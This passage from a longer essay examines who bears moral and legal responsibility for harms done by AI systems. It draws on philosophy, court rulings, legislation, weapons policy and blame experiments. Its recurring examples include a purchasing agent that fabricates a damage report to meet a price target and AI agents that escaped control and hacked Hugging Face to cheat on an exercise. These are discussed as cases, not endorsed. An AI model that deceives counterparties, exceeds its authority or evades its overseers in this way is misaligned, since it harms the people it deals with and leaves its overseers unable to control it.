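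Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies a test that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit designed for organised groups. To be responsible, an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai accepts that an AI system may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but doubts that it has the control to act on them. This doubt seems less justified for the purchasing agent, which could have told the manager that it had missed the target, or for the OpenAI agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. For systems like these, a lack of moral understanding may be a bigger obstacle to responsibility than a lack of control.

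### Matthias's learning lifts

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary products, whose makers hand over control by telling users what to expect. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users have no reason to expect that.

Matthias thinks machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to how the people who work there move around. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. It also cannot remove all such errors, because the lifts learn by trial and error. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold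 people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Few people would call a lift more than an instrument. So if Matthias is right, a responsibility gap can open even when everyone agrees that the machine is a tool, because people can't predict or control it.

The argument applies less directly to a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release, because the developer can test the same model that customers will use. But no developer can test a purchasing agent on every order, supplier and target it will encounter.

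### Sparrow's killer robots

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not misidentified them, and it has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all.

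The programmers may have warned the army that the robot could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous system can also make choices that they did not predict or encourage, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the robot into battle, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery that may miss. But Sparrow thinks that if the robot really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for decisions he or she did not control.

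The robot itself could be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Courtenage replies that people punish companies, which cannot suffer either. But punishing or suing a company is a way to affect the people in it, and a robot has no people in it.

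Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but concludes that it would be wrong to use robots that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He did not think that the autonomous weapons of 2007 had reached that point.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. A hired killer acts autonomously, but the person who pays for the killing is also responsible for the death. Sparrow could answer that the person who paid wanted the victim dead, while the officer did not want a massacre.

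Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers is a better test. He says that children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, which makes it problematic to hold their commanders responsible either. But suppose a commander gives rifles to ten-year-olds and tells them not to shoot civilians. If they shoot some, most of us would blame the commander severely, because he armed children he had no good reason to trust. The same reasoning applies to an officer who launches a robot without good reason to trust its choices. This is different from ordering a massacre and may deserve a different punishment, but that doesn't mean that nobody is to blame.

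### Risk, oversight and role

One reply to both arguments is that people can be responsible for taking a known risk, even if they could not predict the particular harm. Matthias considers statistical predictions, for example that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, but dismisses them because they do not rule out errors. This seems too quick. Suppose tests show that the purchasing agent fakes a document in one order out of 500, and the hotel group places 2,000 orders a year. The group should then expect about four frauds a year. If the orders are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.998 to the power of 2,000, or about 2%. The group could be almost certain that at least one supplier would lose money, even though nobody could say which. If it went ahead without any checks, not knowing which supplier would not excuse it.

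A company can also make someone responsible for oversight. The hotel group could require an employee to approve every damage claim before the agent sends it. An employee who approved the £800 claim without looking at the towels would then be at fault.

Sparrow expects armies to abandon this kind of oversight because battles will become too fast for people to make the decisions. Matthias describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, where requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the purpose. Neither reason applies to towels, since the hotel can wait a day for someone to inspect them.

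A more serious problem for the hotel is that overseers may trust the machine too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after misidentifying it as a military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had identified it correctly but did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed its sophisticated Aegis defence system had better information. Oversight can also be a way of shifting blame. If the hotel group gave one employee 300 claims an hour to approve, the group would deserve most of the blame for any fraud the employee missed.

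Responsibility can also come with a role. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for what the robots do. If the hotel group's purchasing director accepted responsibility for the agent in this way, the mill would know whom to ask for an explanation and a refund, and the director would have a strong reason to supervise the agent.

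But accepting responsibility doesn't make someone guilty. Government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met, and people may respect them for it without thinking they did anything wrong. The blank check ensures that someone answers for the harm, which may be enough for the mill, since it mainly wants its £800 back. But there may still be nobody who deserves blame.

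Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. One might argue that a robot is responsible if it really makes decisions, and that the people behind it are responsible if it doesn't. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, because they make decisions without being fully responsible.

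A better reason for doubt is that a gap in blame arises only if everyone involved was careful, from the people who designed and tested the system to those who supervised it, and that may be rare. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had received a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. As more such incidents become public, it becomes harder for a company to argue that it could not have known. This makes gaps less common but doesn't rule them out.

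### Who is to blame for the towels?

None of these philosophers discusses a purchasing agent. The table applies their theories to the hotel's case.

| Theory | System | Developer | Hotel group | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Part of the wrongdoing, but not a moral agent | Answers for the design and its risks | Answers for deploying it | Answers for how he or she used it |
| Johnson and Powers | Fell below the standards of its role | May be accountable for that failure | As the client, should limit its authority | Should give it accurate information and clear limits |
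| Floridi and Sanders | Accountable, so people may modify or delete it, but not responsible | Responsible if its part is clear enough | Responsible if its part is clear enough | Responsible if his or her part is clear enough |
| Véliz | Neither accountable nor responsible | Depends on what it did and knew | Depends on what it did and knew | Depends on what he or she did and knew |
| Courtenage | Excused by its design | Left open | Left open | Left open |
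| Matthias | Source of the error, but not responsible | Not responsible if it could not predict or control the lie | Not responsible if it lacked control | Not responsible if he or she lacked control |
| Sparrow | Not responsible, because it cannot suffer | Not responsible if the agent really chose to lie | Unfair to blame if the agent really chose to lie | Unfair to blame if the agent really chose to lie |
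| Champagne and Tonkens | Not responsible | No special responsibility | A senior person who has accepted responsibility answers | No special responsibility |

Johnson, Véliz and Courtenage all deny that the AI system is a moral agent, but only Johnson says which people we should examine. So even if all three are right, someone still has to work out who is to blame.

Small changes to the facts can matter more than the choice of theory. If the developer knew but didn't disclose that the agent sometimes faked documents, the developer deserves most of the blame. If the developer recommended human approval of damage claims and the hotel group switched it off to save time, the hotel group deserves most of the blame. If the manager knew that the mill wouldn't go below £18,800 and told the agent to reach £18,000 "whatever it takes", much of the blame shifts to the manager. If everyone took reasonable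 care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the hotel group should still return the money.

We can make all these judgements without deciding whether the agent has purposes of its own, but its abilities affect how much care is reasonable. If a system finds its own ways of reaching a target, a list of forbidden methods will probably miss some, so the people who use it should also check how it got its results. Evidence that AI systems pursue goals is therefore a reason to expect more care from developers and users.

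### Accidents with tools and fraud by employees

A machine can be only an instrument and still do harm that is no person's fault. Matthias gives an example. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. In this version of the story, the vehicle makes no decisions, but Matthias says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost.

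In other accidents, several people are at fault and the blame is hard to divide among them, even though the machine is only a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the case and found it hard to blame any one person.

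People can still be responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The employees were clearly moral agents, and the bank had dismissed about 5,300 of them. But many people also blamed the executives who had set the targets and failed to stop the fraud, and the chief executive left within weeks.

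Employers are morally to blame in fewer cases than they are legally liable, and their blame depends on how they choose, instruct and supervise their employees. If an employee had invented the stained towels, we would blame the employee for the lie, and might also blame the manager for setting a tough target and never asking how the employee had met it. The manager would be no less careless if software had done the employee's job.

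## How law classifies AI and assigns liability

A moral philosopher can leave open the question of who is responsible in place of a machine, as Courtenage does, but a judge has to rule on it. If the mill sued over its £800, the judge would have to order someone to pay or dismiss the claim. Patent examiners and armies also have to make decisions about AI before people agree on what it is. Many officials have explicitly adopted the instrument view, so their rules show how well it works in practice.

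### Inventions and inventors

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the inventor on a US patent must be a human being. The court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named an AI system as the only inventor on his patent applications. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on November 28, 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The office describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases.

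The inventor is whoever conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in one's mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiment, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

Suppose a chemist wants a coating that keeps ice off aircraft wings. If she works out the formula herself and uses AI to check her calculations, she conceived the coating. If she instead asks AI for such a coating and it returns a formula she would never have thought of, she had only a goal until she read the answer. She can then describe the coating in detail, but she could also do that after reading a colleague's notebook, and the colleague would still be the inventor.

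An AI system cannot be the inventor, so the second coating may not have one. The guidance doesn't spell out the consequence, but it seems that nobody can get a valid patent and that anyone who learns the formula may use it. In a close parallel, the guidance's rules for plants require an inventor to have helped create a new plant as well as noticing that it was special. The guidance cites the case of Walter Beineke, who failed to get patents on two superior oak trees he had noticed growing in someone's yard. A chemist who picks the best of an AI system's suggestions may be in much the same position.

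In practice she may well get her patent, because the patent office generally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. She could lose it later if she sues a competitor for copying the coating and the competitor shows that no person conceived it. US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics, so Anthropic had no patent to lose by announcing that its model found the core of the 3-SAT method with "no human input". A company that said the same about a new drug could lose its patent on the drug.

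To support its view of AI as a tool, the patent office quotes earlier decisions that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. Those decisions were about help from people. Samuel Morse consulted scientists about the telegraph, and the Supreme Court held that he was still its inventor. The scientists were agents, so the rule about minor help would be the same if AI systems were agents too.

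The comparison with human helpers fails when the helper supplies half the invention. Two chemists who each contribute half can be joint inventors and share a patent, but if an AI system contributes half, the only person involved has conceived just half the invention. The patent office's February 2024 guidance handled this by borrowing the test for joint inventors, which required only a significant contribution from the person. The office withdrew that approach because a tool cannot be a joint inventor. On a strict reading, the chemist must now have conceived the whole coating herself, so calling AI an instrument makes her patent harder to get. Examiners may read the test more generously.

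### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight, and argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability.

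The idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity may have been the tribunal's own reading of the airline's case. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the tribunal member, who wrote that the airline suggested this "in effect" and had not explained why it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives.

The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and saw no difference between it and a static page. Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been more like an employee, because companies are also liable for wrong information their employees give. To avoid liability, the airline would have needed a chatbot that was independent of it, like a separate travel agency. The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but legislators in California took note of it.

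### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that AI systems are "tools used by human beings", not responsible actors. It added that nobody seemed to have tried the barred defence in California, and that it would probably fail anyway.

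The law still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much other people were at fault. Suppose the mill were in California and sued both the hotel group and the developer of the purchasing agent. Neither could use the defence that the agent had invented the stains by itself, but each could argue that nobody would expect purchasing software to forge an inspection report, or that the other was more at fault.

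A defendant may not argue that the AI acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and a good lawyer will often be able to turn the first argument into the second. In an early analysis, the Assembly's Judiciary Committee predicted that defendants would argue that AI had acted unforeseeably, and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill might exclude evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted law expressly allows that evidence, so defendants can still argue that the AI acted unforeseeably.

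The law may still make a difference, because a defendant who argues that the harm was unforeseeable has to address what people tested, what they knew and what warnings they received. If defendants could simply blame the machine, a case might end before anyone asked about those things.

It also doesn't depend on the committee's opinion that AI systems are tools, which appears only in the commentary. In the law itself, legislators defined AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and produces outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", a definition that even someone convinced that AI agents have their own goals could accept.

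### Software that rejects job applicants

In law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another, such as an estate agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening software from Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

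US discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of the companies that used its software, because they had given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted this with supplying a spreadsheet. As Mobley described it, the software took part in the decision and did not just apply criteria that employers had set. She also saw no reason to treat a rejection by software differently from a rejection by a person, since such a distinction would let employers avoid discrimination law by automating.

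The agent in *Mobley v. Workday* would be the company, not its software, but what the software could do affected whether the company might be liable. If it had only sorted applicants by a rule that each employer wrote, Workday would have been like the maker of a filing cabinet, and only the employers would have been answerable for the results. The more of the decision the software made, the easier it was to bring its maker into the case. Rehak fears the opposite, that talk of AI systems deciding things will make it harder to hold their makers responsible.

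In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

### AI as a product

A person whose kettle explodes does not usually have to prove that an engineer was careless to claim compensation. The European Union is extending this approach to AI through its 2024 product liability directive, which replaces one from 1985 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

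An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

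Matthias thought it unjust to blame the manufacturer of a learning lift for behaviour it could not predict. Under the directive, if such a lift learned to close its doors too fast and broke a passenger's arm, the manufacturer would probably have to pay, whether or not it deserved blame. But it would owe nothing to the executive who missed his meeting, because the directive covers death, injury, psychological harm and damage to private property or data, not purely financial loss. The directive wouldn't help the mill either, or the traveller with a room in the wrong Naples. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with rules for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

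The directive also helps people who cannot explain what went wrong inside a machine. If a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume a defect once the injured person shows that one is likely. A manufacturer that refuses to hand over relevant evidence faces a similar presumption. Manufacturers still have defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can exclude this defence.

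American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, deceptive trade practices and violations of product liability laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

"Product" is the legal category that best fits the view of AI as an instrument, because ordinary products such as kettles have no aims. But a judge can apply the category to an AI system without deciding whether the system has aims. A robot that pursues a goal by pushing people out of the way is defective because it is dangerous, whatever explains its behaviour.

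### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", he said, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and people must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. OpenAI, by contrast, had called the attack evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

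Both descriptions could be accurate. Nobody directs a car that rolls down a hill, but somebody may have left the handbrake off. California similarly accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI competed unfairly, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Both claims focus on OpenAI's own conduct, so the state can pursue them without proving anything about the purposes of the AI agents.

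In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These statements are compatible if the state only has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. Similarly, the hotel group could expect frauds without knowing which supplier would lose money. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks, and how much they help the state also depends on how many came before the attack in July.

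OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This argument might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it might also help the state show that OpenAI had reason to expect the problem.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is almost nothing to OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 700 AI agents in the attack, each defendant would owe $1.75 million. The state's other requests matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

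### Smart weapons and dumb ones

The US government firmly treats autonomous weapons as instruments. Once someone activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Characterization of the systems under consideration* (2020), a US statement to a UN group of experts, calls them "tools for human use", however sophisticated they are, and says that "machines are not intervening moral agents". In law, another person's free choice can sometimes break the link between what someone did and the harm that followed. If a builder leaves a ladder in a garden and a burglar climbs it, most of the responsibility is the burglar's. The US position is that a weapon can never break the link in this way, so the people who use it remain responsible.

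The statement adds that smart weapons, like dumb ones, cannot violate the law of war, because that law places duties on states and people, not machines. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the weapons lack agency. The law of war places no duties on cavalry horses either, and a horse can decide for itself where to go.

One of the statement's examples is a missile that can recognise tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank they have picked out, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack any tank it finds. So the classification depends on how people use the weapon, much as Claude was an extender in Majdoddin's research but not in the search that found the 3-SAT algorithm.

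In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States also accepted that autonomous weapons are "fundamentally different from other weapons", because their users can rely on them to select targets. It therefore concluded that engineers should think about the law of war when they program a weapon, since some decisions about targets now happen at that stage. US policy requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The government calls these weapons tools but has special rules for them, which makes sense, since it also has special rules for explosives.

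The submission cites the Patriot as a system that can select and engage targets and that states have used for decades "without legal controversy". If the shooting down of the British Tornado caused no legal controversy, that may be because little law applied to it, so the lack of controversy is not very reassuring.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, agrees with the United States that humans make the decision to attack. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) says that this is always so, even if people talk as though the weapon decided, and that humans remain accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful.

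The law requires people who use autonomous weapons to tell civilians from combatants and to cancel attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. But the Red Cross thinks someone who activates such a weapon will probably not know what it will hit, or when and where. It concludes that the user has to judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base may be a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he wants to sell them. A sensor cannot detect the difference, and the user made the decision before the theft began.

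The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It thinks that weapons that use machine learning will often belong to the second group, and compares using them to firing blind. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, with limits on time and area and no civilians nearby. The proposal is modelled on how states have regulated landmines, which the Red Cross regards as crude autonomous weapons. States agreed limits on mines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, and in 1997 most states banned mines that a person can set off.

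The United States objects that existing law is enough, and that new bans could lead armies to keep using less precise weapons that kill more civilians. That could be true of a missile that recognises tanks well. The argument is weaker when nobody can predict a weapon's behaviour, because an army could not know beforehand that it would be more precise.

The two sides also disagree about the word "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or human judgment and control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but is not exercising judgment. For example, operators of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate lists of people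 to target, often spent about 20 seconds on each name. This supports the American argument that human approval alone is not enough, but it also suggests that a flexible standard of "appropriate" judgment could come to require almost nothing in a long war.

Both sides hold that people decide and answer for the result, and neither bases its argument on whether weapons are agents. They disagree about how much someone must know before activating a weapon, and agreeing that a weapon is a tool does not resolve this disagreement.

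### The Geneva conference

States discussed how to regulate autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible international instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

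The conference ended early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

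Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. For now, the general law of war applies to these weapons, along with any rules that states set for themselves.

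### Tools, employees and wild animals

Calling AI a tool makes people harder to sue in some civil cases, though governments and companies often say it keeps people responsible. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a work exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had chosen and trained that employee. An AI system is not an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that negligence by OpenAI or its staff caused the damage. Weil thinks that would be difficult, because nobody has established what reasonable care means in testing such models, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face has said it does not plan to sue.

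Treating AI systems like employees would create a different problem. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer is too rough with a customer at the door, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, Weil says, a company would be liable for what its AI system did in pursuit of an assigned task, but probably not for what it did in pursuit of an unintended goal it had acquired in training. Judges would then have to determine which goal the system was pursuing, using evidence like that from CoinRun or the Hugging Face transcripts. Companies would also have a reason to argue that their systems had acted on goals of their own.

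Laws that require intent are hard to apply to AI, whether it is a tool or an agent. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer "intentionally" without permission. When a burglar uses a crowbar, the intent is the burglar's. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, the AI agents did the planning, and apparently no person meant it to happen. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that, according to several law firms, no court has considered how to establish intent in such a case. An appeals court ruled on August 5, 2026, that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were working for human users.

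A criminal charge against a developer would be harder still. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Ryan Calo says the company would have to have been at least reckless. He expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in civil claims from now on.

Fraud raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It normally requires someone who knows a statement is false and means to deceive. The purchasing agent sent the mill a made-up report, but the manager knew nothing about it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They propose that courts ask whether the people who use these programs met an objective standard of care, instead of looking for a state of mind in the programs.

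Weil prefers the rule for wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was good. The table shows what the victim of a harmful AI agent would have to prove under each approach.

| If judges treated the AI agent like | What would the victim have to prove? | Would it matter how careful the company was? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | That a person or company was negligent, and that this caused the harm | Yes |
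| A product, under the EU directive | That it was defective, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged private property or data | Not usually |
| An employee | That it did something wrongful in the course of its assigned work | No |
| A wild animal | That it caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | No |

The wild-animal rule would make companies pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might discourage them from running tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Some lawyers would rather keep negligence for that reason. But under the wild-animal rule, judges would not have to decide whether an AI agent has intentions or whose purposes it was serving. The law already holds keepers liable for harm their tigers do, even though tigers have purposes of their own.

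## How people assign blame and credit to AI

Rehak expects people to go easier on a company if they hear its AI described as an agent. People who dislike the word "tool" expect a different mistake, that users will get credit or blame for things they barely controlled because the word hides how much the system did by itself. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, mostly by giving volunteers a short story and asking how much blame or credit each character deserves.

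### Who painted *Edmond de Belamy*?

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a computer-generated portrait, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, the Paris art collective that had chosen and printed the image, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious appears to have used code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had put online. Neither Barrat nor the researchers who invented the method received any of the money.

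*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 320 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some participants read that a human artist had used an AI as a tool to make a picture, and others read that the AI was itself the artist. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible the AI was, and how responsible four human parties were: the artist who trained the program, the curator who picked the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the AI learned from. They then divided $400,000 in winnings or fines among those four.

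Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, as Rehak would predict. But they also held the technologist more responsible, and they moved the money in the same direction. The word "agent" shifted responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. If people judge businesses the same way, which this experiment can't show, calling the hotel group's purchasing software an agent would help the hotel group and hurt the developer. The effect on OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, is harder to guess.

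The wording changed how much accountability participants assigned, but both groups still considered the artist the most accountable of the four, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

In a smaller study of roughly 130 people, Epstein and colleagues kept the wording the same and asked participants how humanlike the AI seemed. Those who found it more humanlike than average gave it a mean responsibility score of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03. The link was stronger when the picture had broken the law than when it had sold well. People who blamed the AI more did not blame the artist less, and they gave higher scores to the technologist and the crowd. In these ratings, people can assign responsibility to a machine without assigning less to a human.

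The agent version of the story described the AI as acting independently and also used humanlike language about it, so Epstein and colleagues cannot tell which of these mattered. They also emphasise that they measured what people think about accountability and make no claim about who should be accountable. That is the right way to read all experiments of this kind, because Barrat wrote the code however much credit participants gave him.

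### The robot on the potato farm

Describing a machine in more humanlike terms might also make people think it knew what it was doing, and so blame it. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) tested this by giving 347 people a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. In half the versions, people nearby become seriously ill.

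The simplest Jarvis has concepts of potatoes, dollars and crop yields, but not of pollution or human health. A more sophisticated Jarvis has those too, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most sophisticated version also has something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" from running low on battery.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say that it knew about the danger. Adding emotions made no further difference. Véliz thinks that a thing without feelings cannot be responsible. Participants did not judge the robots that way, but her argument is about whether such judgments would be right.

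Participants also rated the company. When its robot was more sophisticated, they thought the company had acted less wrongly and had known less about the risk. They seemed to blame the company less too, but the evidence for this fell just short of the usual standard. If the robot's sophistication had no effect on that blame, differences this large would still occur by chance in about one in 18 experiments.

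Kneer and Stuart conclude that people may move blame from companies to sophisticated machines, and advise against describing AI systems as having rich mental lives. But participants may instead have been judging how careless the company was. Letting a machine with no idea of pollution choose a fertiliser is more careless than letting a machine that understands the danger choose it, so participants could have blamed the company less in the second case without moving any blame to the machine.

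In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people similar stories in which Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee and usually blamed the robot somewhat less. Blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser was polluting the water than on which of the three Jarvis was. When participants could say that the robot only "knew" this, in quotation marks, most did not choose that weaker claim.

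In the strangest result, people blamed the robot less when neighbours fell ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of excusing humans once somebody has been hurt. If so, Rehak should find this reassuring. But the effect was barely significant statistically when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

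In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), by contrast, participants blamed robots more than humans for giving moral advice. The difference was clearest when the adviser had recommended doing nothing, with average blame scores of 5.26 for robots and 3.39 for humans. Stuart and Kneer also describe work by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral rule. An average blame score may therefore combine the answers of people who disagree about whether blaming an artificial agent makes sense.

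### Cars with two drivers

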